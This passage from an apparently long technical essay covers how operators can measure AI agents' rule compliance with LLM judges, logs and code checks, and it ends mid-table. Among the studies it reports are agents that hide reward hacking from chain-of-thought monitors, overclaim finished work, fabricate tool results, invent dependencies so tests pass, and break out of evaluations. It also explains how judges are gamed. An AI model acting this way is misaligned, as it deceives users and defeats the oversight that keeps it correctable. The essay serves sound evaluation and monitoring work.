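Rare violations make it worse. By Chen and colleagues' formulas, the judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity would save about 60% of the human labels if 30% of runs broke the rule, but only about 7% if 1% did. (Their simulations didn't go below a rate of 10%.)

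Using the judge with the Rogan-Gladen correction can require more human labels than ignoring the judge. To estimate a 1% violation rate to within half a percentage point either way, people would have to label about 1,600 random runs without the judge, but about 22,500 with the correction, even if the judge's verdicts were unlimited. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the general condition for the correction to work better than human labels alone. For this judge, the true rate must be between 17% and 83%. Even with 99% sensitivity and specificity, the rate would have to be above about 1%. None of the seven judges tested on the chatbot comparisons met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

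### Testing whether the rate is below a limit

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, address the claim an operator would most like to make, that the violation rate is below some limit *α*. They assume that it isn't, and certify the model only if the data would be unlikely in that case. People label a small random sample, from which the operator estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The judge then labels a much larger sample. If the violation rate were exactly *α*, the expected flag rate would be

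$$\alpha' = Se\,\alpha + (1-Sp)(1-\alpha)$$

The model passes if the judge's actual flag rate is below a stricter cut-off, which for a 5% risk of wrongly certifying is

$$c=\alpha'-1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n}+\frac{\alpha^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}}$$

Here *n* is the number of runs that only the judge labeled, and *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>0</sub> are the numbers of violations and compliant runs in the human-labeled sample. The last two terms make the test stricter when there are few human labels to measure the judge's errors.

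Suppose humans label a random sample of 1,000 runs and find 10 violations, and a judge correctly classifies 90% of the violations and 90% of the compliant runs. The judge then flags 10.8% of 100,000 further runs. The agent passes a test for a violation rate below 5%, which requires the judge to flag less than 12.3% of runs, but fails a test for a rate below 2%, where the cut-off is 10.0%. The human labels alone put the rate below 1.7% with 95% confidence, so adding the judge's 100,000 verdicts made the test weaker.

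Feng and colleagues prove when this happens and recommend using the judge only if it is accurate enough for the rates involved. One of their main illustrations uses a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts, and an accurate judge helps a lot at that limit. Their tests on toxic comments and chatbot safety mostly agree with the theory, although versions of PPI usually did better.

The paper describes the 5% risk as guaranteed, but its theorem adds an error term that shrinks only as the samples grow, including the sample of labeled violations. With 10 labeled violations, the real risk could differ noticeably from 5%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may lose precision for rare failures. They also warn that operators must use separate data to pick the best of several judges, because a judge chosen for its results on the labeled sample will look better than it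 is.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) improve failure-rate estimates based on few labels by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range, which they estimate from the same labels. This reduced the estimate's squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also grouped cases by the judge's confidence. But the estimate is biased if the true error rates fall outside the range.

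### When the judge's error rates change

All these methods use error rates from labeled runs to interpret verdicts on other runs, so they fail if the judge's error rates differ on the new runs. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), judges marked exam answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09, barely better than chance, for Gemma's.

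Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction, with one set of error rates for both models, made the error worse. It put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points that excluded the true difference. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 14 points.

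Reusing a judge's error rates after upgrading the model behind an agent is like reusing Qwen's error rates for Gemma. The rates can also change with a new policy, a new group of users, or training the agent against the judge. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, stating whether the error rates came from the same model, and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models.

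Fresh labels can also mislead if reviewers don't choose the runs at random. Suppose they label mostly suspicious runs, and 30% of the labeled sample are violations, compared with 1% of the deployment. A judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity would flag 34% of the sample, which is 4 points too many. PPI would subtract those 4 points from the deployment's 10.8% flag rate, giving 6.8%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 1%, because it only requires sensitivity and specificity to be the same in the sample and the deployment. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* favors it for this reason, despite its wide intervals.

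Rogan-Gladen also fails if reviewers choose runs by the judge's verdict. If they label only flagged runs, they will find only violations that the judge caught, so the judge's sensitivity will appear to be 100%. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) deliberately chose ten runs by verdict for each of three judges: four flagged, three passed and three borderline. It presents this as a check for serious miscalibration and says that ten runs per judge are too few to bound the error rate tightly. Even ten correct verdicts on random runs would be consistent with an error rate as high as about 26%.

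Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests it on recent conversations from its products, which keeps the sample close to the users and tasks that matter. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes the method: the new model writes the next reply in each conversation, and OpenAI estimates how common each known kind of misbehavior will be. After release, OpenAI repeats the measurement on actual traffic to check its predictions. Its *deployment simulation* page still recommends traditional tests for severe but rare risks, which random traffic may not contain.

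*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) avoids relying on fixed error rates by checking decisions continuously. A judge gives each decision a confidence score. People review every decision below a threshold and a random share, say 5%, of those above it. At that rate, each error found above the threshold represents about 20 errors there, so it raises the threshold sharply, while an error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. If the reviewers are always right, this keeps the share of errors that escape review close to a target, such as 10%, even if the agent or the judge changes.

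The guarantee depends on how many errors there are. The escaped share stays within

$$\frac{1/\eta+1/\gamma}{N}$$

of the target on average, where *γ* is the spot-check rate, *η* is the step size for moving the threshold, and *N* is the expected number of errors. With a spot-check rate of 5% and a step size of 0.1, this is one percentage point after 3,000 errors but 60 points after 50. Gibbs and colleagues offer a different error measure for agents that rarely fail.

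## What happens when the agent is trained to satisfy the grader?

Researchers have mostly tested judges on agents that were not selected for passing the judge. But operators rerun an agent when its output fails, keep the prompt with the best pass rate, or use a judge's verdicts as a training reward. Each of these practices selects for passing, whether the agent complied or committed a violation that the judge missed.

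Suppose a judge passes 10% of violating traces, and a retry loop produces 20 variants of a run that all break the rule. If the judge's errors on the variants are independent, the chance that it passes at least one is

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$$

A better judge delays the problem without removing it:

| Violating traces the judge passes | 1 variant | 20 variants | 100 variants | 1,000 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
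| 10% | 10% | 88% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

If an agent can retry up to 20 times until the judge passes it, a pass is almost no evidence of compliance. Suppose the agent always breaks the rule on 10% of its tasks and always complies on the rest, and the judge passes 90% of compliant runs and 10% of violating ones. With one attempt per task, 1.2% of passed runs contain a violation. With up to 20 attempts, 8.9% do, which is barely below the 10% the operator would assume without a judge.

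The 88% depends heavily on the verdicts being independent. If the judge gave every variant of a run the same verdict, 20 attempts would succeed no more often than one. If half of the violating runs could never pass and the judge passed 20% of the variants of the other half, the average pass rate would still be 10%, but 20 attempts would succeed only 49% of the time. Variants of one run are similar, so random rewording probably succeeds less than 88% of the time. But training, unlike random rewording, makes passing behavior more likely with each round, and it usually involves far more than 20 attempts.

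### How training changes the violations that remain

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt many tasks and makes the behavior behind high-scoring attempts more common. A toy example shows how this affects a judge's error rate. At first, 90% of attempts comply, 9% break the rule obviously and 1% break it in a way the judge rarely detects. The judge passes 90% of the compliant attempts, 5% of the obvious violations and 95% of the subtle ones. After each round of training, each kind of attempt becomes more or less common in proportion to how often it passed.

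| Rounds of training | Runs that break the rule | Violations the judge catches | Runs the judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 86% | 82% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 34% | 90% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 7% | 90% |
| 100 | 71% | 5% | 94% |

The first two rounds reduce violations by almost nine-tenths. But the remaining violations are mostly ones the judge misses, so its sensitivity drops sharply even though the judge hasn't changed. An operator who still assumed a sensitivity of 86% would greatly overestimate the share of remaining violations that the judge catches.

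The later rise comes from false alarms. The judge passes 95% of hidden violations but only 90% of compliant runs, so training slowly favors the violations. They become as common as compliance after about 83 rounds. If a stricter judge passed only 75% of compliant runs and still passed 95% of hidden violations, this would take about 19 rounds. Real training is less crude and has other rewards, so the table illustrates a mechanism but doesn't predict how fast it works.

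### The Gemini 4 Argon incident

Google found a similar pattern in a real training run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an analysis of an existing small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

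A judge that relied on the model admitting its shortcuts could therefore have caught at most 88.8% of them at the start and 63.6% at the end. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number the model didn't admit roughly quadrupled. This estimate is imprecise because the 26% counts features of solutions, not confirmed shortcuts. Anyone who tracked only the wording would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

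In a comparable Google run, the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. But this was one small run with one comparison, and Google analyzed it after the fact. The size of the effect could be quite different in another model.

### Other evidence

An earlier OpenAI study, *CoT Monitoring*, deliberately included in the training reward a judge's score of the model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before it acts. With light optimization, the agents became more capable and better behaved, much like the first rounds of the toy model. Models can learn to hide their misbehavior from such a judge if optimization continues.

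Misleading reasoning can also appear when nobody penalizes the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* trained open models on tasks where cheating was possible. One version of the training included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its original behavior. The model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem, possibly because honest-sounding text was closer to what it wrote before training.

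*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that altering only an agent's written reasoning can change judges' verdicts. Warning the judges reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. Judges that were about equally accurate on the original runs differed widely in how much the altered reasoning affected them, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't show which judge will resist this manipulation.

Training can select for behavior that satisfies the grader even if the agent knows nothing about it, but some agents look for the grader. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that OpenAI agents that broke out of a July 2026 evaluation mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that goes outside the task's own story, and has seen it increase across alignment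 tests, capability tests and games. OpenAI says metagaming is harmless by itself but necessary for getting around monitoring.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Fewer violations would help any operator, but they don't measure a judge's sensitivity. In the toy model, violations also fell sharply at first, just as the judge stopped catching them.

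### Keep the grader out of the training signal

The most direct protection is to train with one grader and certify with another. Google's comparison run supports this, since the model kept mentioning its shortcuts when the grader had no access to its reasoning. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Separating the graders adds no false alarms, because the certifying judge stays the same. But the operator then can't use its best judge to improve the agent, and *CoT Monitoring* suggests that doing so would help, at least under light optimization. However, rewards that a model can game may do damage beyond the training tasks. According to Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), the possible effects after deployment include sabotage of code and oversight, and deceptive tool use.

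The separation also has to cover the people who run the project. If a team trains five versions of an agent and ships the one the certifying judge scores highest, that selection optimizes the agent against the judge, though much more weakly than training would. A record of how many versions the judge has scored would at least let an auditor estimate the effect.

### Hold back a second, independent check

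Suppose selection has produced violating runs that pass the first judge 88% of the time. If a second check catches 90% of violations and its errors are independent of the first judge's, 8.8% of these runs would pass both. If the two checks are language models that share half their misses, as in Yang's tests, 44% would pass both. Code is therefore a better second check wherever it can test the rule.

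A held-back check can also reveal that training has exploited the first one. In the flight-booking study by Mishra and colleagues, judge-flagged hits on the confirmation rule rose from 133 to 302 during training, and a code check confirmed none of them. (The training rewarded flags, so it multiplied false alarms instead of missed violations.)

If the two checks each wrongly flag 10% of compliant runs and their errors are independent, requiring runs to pass both checks raises the false alarm rate from 10% to 19%. An operator can avoid most of the additional false alarms by running the second check only on a random sample. This would show whether the first judge has stopped working, but the second check wouldn't catch violations outside the sample.

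The second check loses its value if the team keeps retraining until the agent passes both. Two independent checks that each pass 10% of violating traces together pass 1%. By the earlier table, at least one of 100 violating variants would pass both checks 63% of the time. Someone outside the development team should probably control the second check and report only the final result.

### Base verdicts on observed effects

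In the Argon run, the wording suggested improvement while the solutions got worse. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when an AI's reasoning is the main clue to a problem. *Gaming the Judge* recommends checking the claims in an agent's reasoning against observable evidence. For the chair purchase, a judge would look for the user's approval message and the payment record, and ignore the agent's own note that it had asked.

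The simplest protection is to remove the agent's reasoning from what the judge reads. When *Gaming the Judge* tested this, the share of successful runs that judges recognized fell by up to 13 points, probably because the reasoning helps a judge interpret the actions. More generally, protections that made judges harder to mislead lowered this share by 10 to 20 points. The paper suggests that they mostly made judges stricter, not better at telling real progress from false claims.

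Those judges assessed task success, but a similar loss in a compliance check would produce more false alarms. A judge that had wrongly flagged 10% of compliant runs would instead wrongly flag 20% to 30%. In a deployment with 99,000 compliant runs, false alarms would rise from 9,900 to between 19,800 and 29,700.

A judge that ignores the agent's reasoning also misses any violations the agent admits there. *CoT Monitoring* found that reading an agent's reasoning can be far more effective at catching reward hacking than reading only its actions and outputs. A sensible compromise is to let the reasoning count against the agent but never in its favor. If the agent writes that it will skip the approval, the judge flags the run for review. If it writes that the user approved, the judge still needs the user's message. This preserves the admissions for as long as the model makes them, but it still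 causes the extra false alarms because the judge also disregards innocent explanations.

All of this assumes that something other than the agent recorded the effects.

### Measure the errors again after each training run

It is hard to predict how training an agent will change a judge's errors. Mishra and colleagues also tried a second training method, which learns only from which attempt scored best and which scored worst, and false hits on the same rule did not rise. The agent, the judge and the rules were the same, so an error rate measured after one kind of training wouldn't have held for the other.

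Newer models may make the problem harder. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how much models can do without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Better base models and some architecture changes let models do more without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), likewise reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in its pre-release tests.

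The new measurement needs new traces, because an unchanged judge rerun on the old set of labeled violations will show about the same sensitivity as before, however much the agent has learned. In the toy model, the old set would still give 86% after two rounds, when the true sensitivity was 7%.

People therefore have to label runs from the newly trained agent, chosen at random rather than by the judge's verdict. This adds no false alarms, but it takes a lot of labor. If the judge's sensitivity is near 90%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 35 labeled violations. If 1% of runs break the rule, reviewers would have to read about 3,500 runs to find that many, and they would have to do it again after the next round of training.

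## Can a log be convincing and still be wrong?

A log is plausible if it reads like the record of a compliant run, and faithful if it states what happened and leaves out nothing the policy depends on. Suppose a log shows a search, a question to the user, the answer "yes" and a payment of $139. If the user never replied and the software filled in "yes" by default, even a perfect judge would pass the run. A checker can assess plausibility from the log alone, but it needs outside evidence to know whether the log is faithful.

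### Who wrote the entry?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort records by origin in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works. The software that runs the agent writes *instrumented* records as events happen. A person or a model adds *inferred* records afterwards, as Mnemom's gateway does when a second model interprets the agent's reasoning. The agent writes *declared* records about itself, which the survey treats as the weakest. An agent's written reasoning is also declared, because it is text the model produced, not an observation of how the model reached its decision.

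For a purchase, the systems the agent acts on also keep records. Any of these accounts can differ from the bank's payment record:

| Who writes the record | Example entry for the chair | How it could differ from the payment record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | "I've ordered the chair you approved for $139" | The bank declined the card, or the agent never called the payment tool |
| The software that runs the agent | A call to pay 139, with the response "timeout" | The payment went through anyway, and a retry charged the user twice |
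| The shop | One order, total $139 | The shop charged $12 for shipping separately |

The bank's record is the best evidence of the amount, but it doesn't show whether the user agreed first. The best evidence of approval is the user's own message or a record from a separate approval step, such as the fingerprint scan in ChatGPT Wallet. An operator therefore has to choose the most reliable source for each clause.

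A single log line can also contain text from different sources. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) separates what the agent wrote, including its tool arguments, from what the environment returned. For example, the "139" in a payment call is what the agent asked to pay, while the amount in the response is what the payment system reported. The method then compares the agent's behavior with both kinds of evidence, but it counts the behavior as consistent even if the only support is something the agent wrote. That may be fine for explaining a run to a user, but it would let an agent justify a payment with its own note that the user had approved it.

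### False reports of finished work

Much of the evidence on false reports comes from coding agents, because researchers can compare their reports with files and command outputs. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions with developers and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true.

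They also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. For example, one agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every database command. The agent had edited the code, so a log of its edits would have supported its claim.

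Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models a task that is easy to check. The agents had to review a set of files that fit within the model's context window, and to state what their review had covered. Code counted a file as opened if even one line unique to that file reached the agent. An LLM judge then compared the agent's report with the list of opened files. These are the results for five of the models and for all 12 together:

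| Model | Runs | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| All 12 models | 1,140 | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

The agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of runs, and their reports misled the user in 80% of those runs. An auditor who counted only explicit false claims would rank Grok-4.6 as the most honest of the five, although it didn't mention the unopened files in more than half of its runs. Agents that falsely claimed a full review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

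If the policy were "review every file before giving an opinion", a judge given only the final report would have no direct evidence against the 409 false claims. The agents' software recorded which files each agent opened, and those tool calls show that all 409 claims are false.

Agents can also overstate the results of their own research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the agents' write-ups overstated their results.

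Comparing reports with records can catch many of these errors. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that checks each claim in a report against the agent's earlier actions. The average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports was 93%, about 13 points higher than when the same model was just asked to look for unfaithful claims. But the human labels were based on the same records, so the score measures how well the detector finds conflicts with the log, not how well it finds errors in the log. For 56 of the 395 challenged claims the team had collected (14%), the records weren't enough to determine what had been wrong.

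### When the tool's answer is missing or misleading

An agent may also report a result that its tool never returned. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values such as an account balance, but made every lookup fail. They counted an answer as dishonest if it presented a value the tool's output couldn't support or declined with a false excuse, such as a lack of permission. In their main test of 688 questions, 14.1% of the answers were dishonest.

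The result depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported the failure. No answers were dishonest when the tool returned an error or timed out. When it returned the status "ok" but had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of answers were dishonest. A shopping agent could face a similar problem if a payment service returned "ok" without an order number. The agent might tell the user that the order is complete, and the "ok" status in the log would support that claim.

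Sethi and colleagues nearly eliminated the problem with one sentence that required the model to write, before it answered, whether the retrieval was OK or had failed. The dishonest share fell to 0.87%, and at least 99.7% of these statements about retrieval were accurate. The statement is still the agent's own account, but a program can compare it with the tool's output.

Fabrication also seems less common when agents retry failed calls. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), most fabrications came from runs in which the agent had retried a failing call at most once. When a tool returned plausible but incomplete data, agents repeated the call in only 55 of 609 runs. Code that compared answers with tool outputs could catch fabrications that a single LLM judgment didn't reliably catch. This check works only if the log contains the outputs, and it would still accept a wrong answer that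 matched a wrong output.

An agent can create the evidence that its logging software then records accurately. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) tested agents on setting up software projects, two of which were impossible to set up correctly. On these two projects, the agents invented a dependency (a component the software needs) in all 24 runs when told to make the tests pass, and in all 24 runs when asked only to report whether the tests passed. If a test then succeeds with the invented component, the log entry "test passed" is accurate, but it is weak evidence about the real software. An auditor would also need a record of how the agent changed the test environment.

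### Four claims about a trading agent

A verdict on a whole run combines several claims, and one can be true when another is false. *FIDES-Live* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) separates four such claims for trading agents built on ten models. The agents traded cryptocurrency at real market prices with simulated money. In each round, an agent could propose orders and commit to a limit, such as holding a minimum share in cash. The software carried out or rejected the orders and gave the agent a receipt, and the agent then reported on its account.

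| Claim | What the audit compared | True in |
|---|---|---|
| The decision was valid | The response and the required format | 7,052 of 7,244 cases (97.4%) |
| The agent kept its commitments | The stated limits and the resulting portfolio | 2,892 of 3,065 cases (94.4%) |
| The account was consistent | The balances and the recorded trades | 7,299 of 7,299 cases (100%) |
| The report was accurate | The report and the receipt | 6,597 of 7,265 cases (90.8%) |

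The totals differ because the audit left out cases it couldn't score, for instance when a model was unavailable. In a smaller test with shares, the audit had no suitable prices for 53 of 255 commitments, so it left them unscored rather than counting them as kept.

The gap between valid decisions and accurate reports was largest for the agent that used DeepSeek V3.2. Its decisions were valid in 98.7% of cases, but its reports were accurate in only 14.3%. In one round with no orders, the agent's written summary correctly said it had submitted none, but the report's field for completed orders contained a 2. A judge that read only the summary would have passed this report.

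The 90.8% is too high as a measure of how often the agents got the facts wrong. Of the 668 failed reports across all ten models, 397 were empty, cut off or in a format the software couldn't read. About 4% of the reports it could read failed the checks.

The commitment rates can also be misleading. The agents kept 97.6% of their commitments in rounds where they proposed no orders, but only 62.6% in rounds where they did. Most of this drop comes from rejected orders, which left the portfolio unchanged, so the agent could miss a target that the trade would have met. In rounds with rejected orders, the agents kept 37 of 131 commitments. In the other rounds with orders, they kept 139 of 150, or 93%. An operator who saw only the 62.6% would probably blame the agents too much. The overall rate of 94.4% obscures how often commitments failed when the agents proposed orders, because 97% of the valid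 decisions contained none.

The perfect score for the accounts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Tian and colleagues' software both simulated the trades and kept the accounts. No exchange or bank had records that could contradict it. Tian and colleagues also confirmed that every listed file matched its stored fingerprint, but they note that this is "not external notarization".

### Signatures, hash chains and attestation

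These fingerprints are *hashes*. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, and in practice any change to the text produces a different string. A hash chain uses this to link log entries. The hash of entry *i* covers both the entry and the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(\text{entry}_i,\ h_{i-1})$$

Suppose entry 3 is the user's answer, "no", and entry 4 is the payment. If someone later changes the answer to "yes", *h*<sub>3</sub> changes, and the stored *h*<sub>4</sub> no longer matches. But an operator who controls the whole log can recalculate both hashes and produce a valid chain. To prevent this, the operator has to send the latest hash to an outsider, say once an hour. The outsider can then detect later changes to any entry that the hash covers, but not changes made before the operator sent it. The outsider can also use the hash to detect whether the operator has cut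 entries off the end, since the shorter chain would still be valid on its own.

A digital signature shows whose key was used to sign an entry. The signer uses a private key to calculate the signature from the text, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the text changes, the old signature no longer matches. But an operator who holds the private key can change the entry and sign it again, and others can detect this only if someone else has kept the original or its hash.

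Hardware attestation shows which program was running. It uses a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't alter, and roughly works like this:

1. The processor calculates a hash of the program as it loads it into the protected area.
2. The processor signs this hash, along with a fresh random number from the auditor, using a key protected by the hardware.
3. The auditor checks the signature and the random number, then compares the hash with that of a program someone has already reviewed.

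If they match, the auditor knows that the reviewed logging program was running and that the proof isn't an old one. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that this doesn't establish intent. Suppose a malicious product page causes the shopping agent to send a password to a stranger. The program hasn't changed, so attestation succeeds, and the agent's credentials are still valid.

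None of these methods makes a false entry true. If the agent writes "user approved" when the user didn't, the software can hash the entry, sign it and run on attested hardware, and every check will pass. Li (2025), in *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native*, proposes that agents sign their own logs and store hashes of them on a shared ledger. This would make it hard for an agent to deny what it wrote, but the log would still be the agent's own account. (The proposal has no experimental results.)

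Wang and colleagues therefore treat the origin of a record and its protection against changes as separate properties. They found no mention of signing, attestation or other ways to reveal tampering in the descriptions of agent logging systems they reviewed. Their selection isn't exhaustive, so systems with these protections may exist, but an operator shouldn't assume that an ordinary agent log has any of them.

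### What never reached the log

Proving that a log is complete is harder than proving that nobody changed it. Numbering the entries makes it possible to detect a deleted entry, but not an action that was never logged. Signing the log doesn't make it complete if the software records only some of the agent's decisions, as Mnemom does with its sampled traces.

An operator can look for missing log entries by comparing the log with someone else's record of the same events. If the bank lists 41 payments and the log contains 40, the log is missing one. This works well for payments because the bank keeps its own list, but the owner of an unfamiliar website won't send the operator a list of the passwords an agent typed there. To check a promise not to enter passwords on such sites, the operator has to force all of the agent's outgoing traffic through software that records it.

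It also helps to have a list of what should be in the log. FIDES-Live's database listed 840 attempt records that were no longer available. Without that list, the auditors might not have known that anything was missing. The records of the completed rounds were intact, but the auditors couldn't fully reconstruct what had happened outside those rounds.

### Designs that make the record harder to fake

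*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a gateway outside the model that refuses any action for which the infrastructure can't produce evidence, so every action that passes through it leaves a record the agent didn't write. High-impact actions also need a token from a separate approval service. That token would be much better evidence that the agent met its duty to ask than a note from the agent.

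Muruaga tested the gateway by inserting an attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker already controlled the model. In the benchmark AgentDojo, the success rate of data theft attacks fell from 75–100% to zero in all four domains. Attacks that manipulated data or settings still succeeded 12.1% of the time, down from 90.5%. The agents' completion rate for legitimate tasks also fell by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points, depending on the configuration. These tests show that the gateway blocks many bad actions, but they don't measure how accurate or complete its records are.

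The design also assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway or the evidence store. It leaves detailed checks of each call's arguments to other software, which would have to confirm that the payment was for the approved chair at the approved price. A record made before the payment also can't show whether the payment succeeded.

*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that checks some tool-call arguments. The agent must state, in fixed fields, what it is about to do and why it is allowed to. A server compares these claims with facts it holds independently, including the user's request and the current policy. A payment must not exceed the amount the agent declared, which must not exceed what the user's request allows. If the request allows $150 and the agent declares $139, a $139 payment passes this check but a $145 payment doesn't. The server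 denies the action if it finds a contradiction and sends uncertain cases to a person.

In 136 scenarios that Zhu and Wang wrote themselves, the server always gave the specified result and accepted none of the 96 clear contradictions. This mostly shows that the software follows its specification. When language models wrote the claims, the recorded results matched the expected ones in 156 of 224 attempts, or 70%. In another test, existing controls already stopped all 12 attacks from going straight through, so the new check only changed those results to outright denials. The design doesn't cover false facts on the server, malicious code inside an approved tool or actions that bypass the server.

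Receipts provide evidence after a tool call. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) describes a wrapper around each tool that records the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the arguments and the result. A separate service signs this receipt. If the agent later reports a different order number, an auditor who has the original result can show that the result matches the hash in the receipt and the agent's version doesn't. But the auditor can't check an amount against a $100 limit from its hash alone, so the operator also has to keep the arguments. The condition of policy checkability therefore still applies when nobody can secretly alter the log.

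Gupta reports that receipts allowed a perfect reconstruction of the agent's actions in 85% of test episodes. That is good for debugging, but it leaves too many gaps to support a claim that an agent never did something. The false alarm rate is unclear because the paper lists it as under 7% in the text but 9% in a table.

Even if a log is well protected against changes, someone still has to check what it means. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) studied agents with different owners that pass a task along a chain. A dishonest agent might alter the list of finished work, or follow the protocol and still pass on a false result. Their auditor therefore combines cryptographic checks of the trace with an LLM that looks for attacks within the protocol's rules. When GPT-6.1 Sol and a smaller open model ran the agents, the auditor detected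 98% of the attacks and blamed the right agent.

This is a strong result, but the 98% covers only attacks, so an operator would also need the false alarm rate on honest runs. An LLM judge still interprets the content, so the weaknesses of LLM judges remain. Laws and colleagues also assume that dishonest agents don't cooperate. If a shopping agent and a seller's agent both certified a false price, their records would agree, and the auditor would need the bank's record to find the discrepancy.

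## Which rules can be checked by code, and what is left over?

Even a complete and accurate log needs a checker that applies the rule correctly. For some clauses, a few lines of code are enough. Code gives the same verdict every time for the same record, and an agent can't change that verdict with persuasive text. But someone first has to translate the clause into code, and the code will repeat any translation error on every run.

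### Writing the duty to ask as code

The simplest place for a check is just before the payment tool runs. Suppose the harness keeps a list of the purchases that the user has approved, each with an item and a price:

```
def may_pay(item, price, approved):
    return price <= 100 or (item, price) in approved
```

If the function returns False, the harness blocks the payment. The agent can buy the $139 chair only if the list contains that chair at that price. If the price rises to $145 after the user agrees, the agent has to ask again.

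The same rule can be written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. *AgentLTL* uses six operators, each evaluated at a particular step of a trace:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G *a* (globally) | *a* holds at this step and every later one |
| F *a* (finally) | *a* holds at this step or some later one |
| X *a* (next) | There is a next step, and *a* holds there |
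| *a* U *b* (until) | *b* holds at this step or a later one, and *a* holds at every step before that |
| *a* W *b* (weak until) | As for U, but *b* may never happen if *a* holds to the end |
| *a* R *b* (release) | *b* holds up to and including the first step where *a* holds, or to the end if *a* never does |

With these operators, the duty to ask becomes

$$\forall p:\ \neg\,\text{pay}(p)\ \ \mathsf{W}\ \ \text{approve}(p)$$

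where *p* stands for any purchase (an item and a price) above $100. In words, the agent doesn't pay for *p* until the user has approved *p*. Here are two short runs:

| Step | Run that passes | Run that fails |
|---|---|---|
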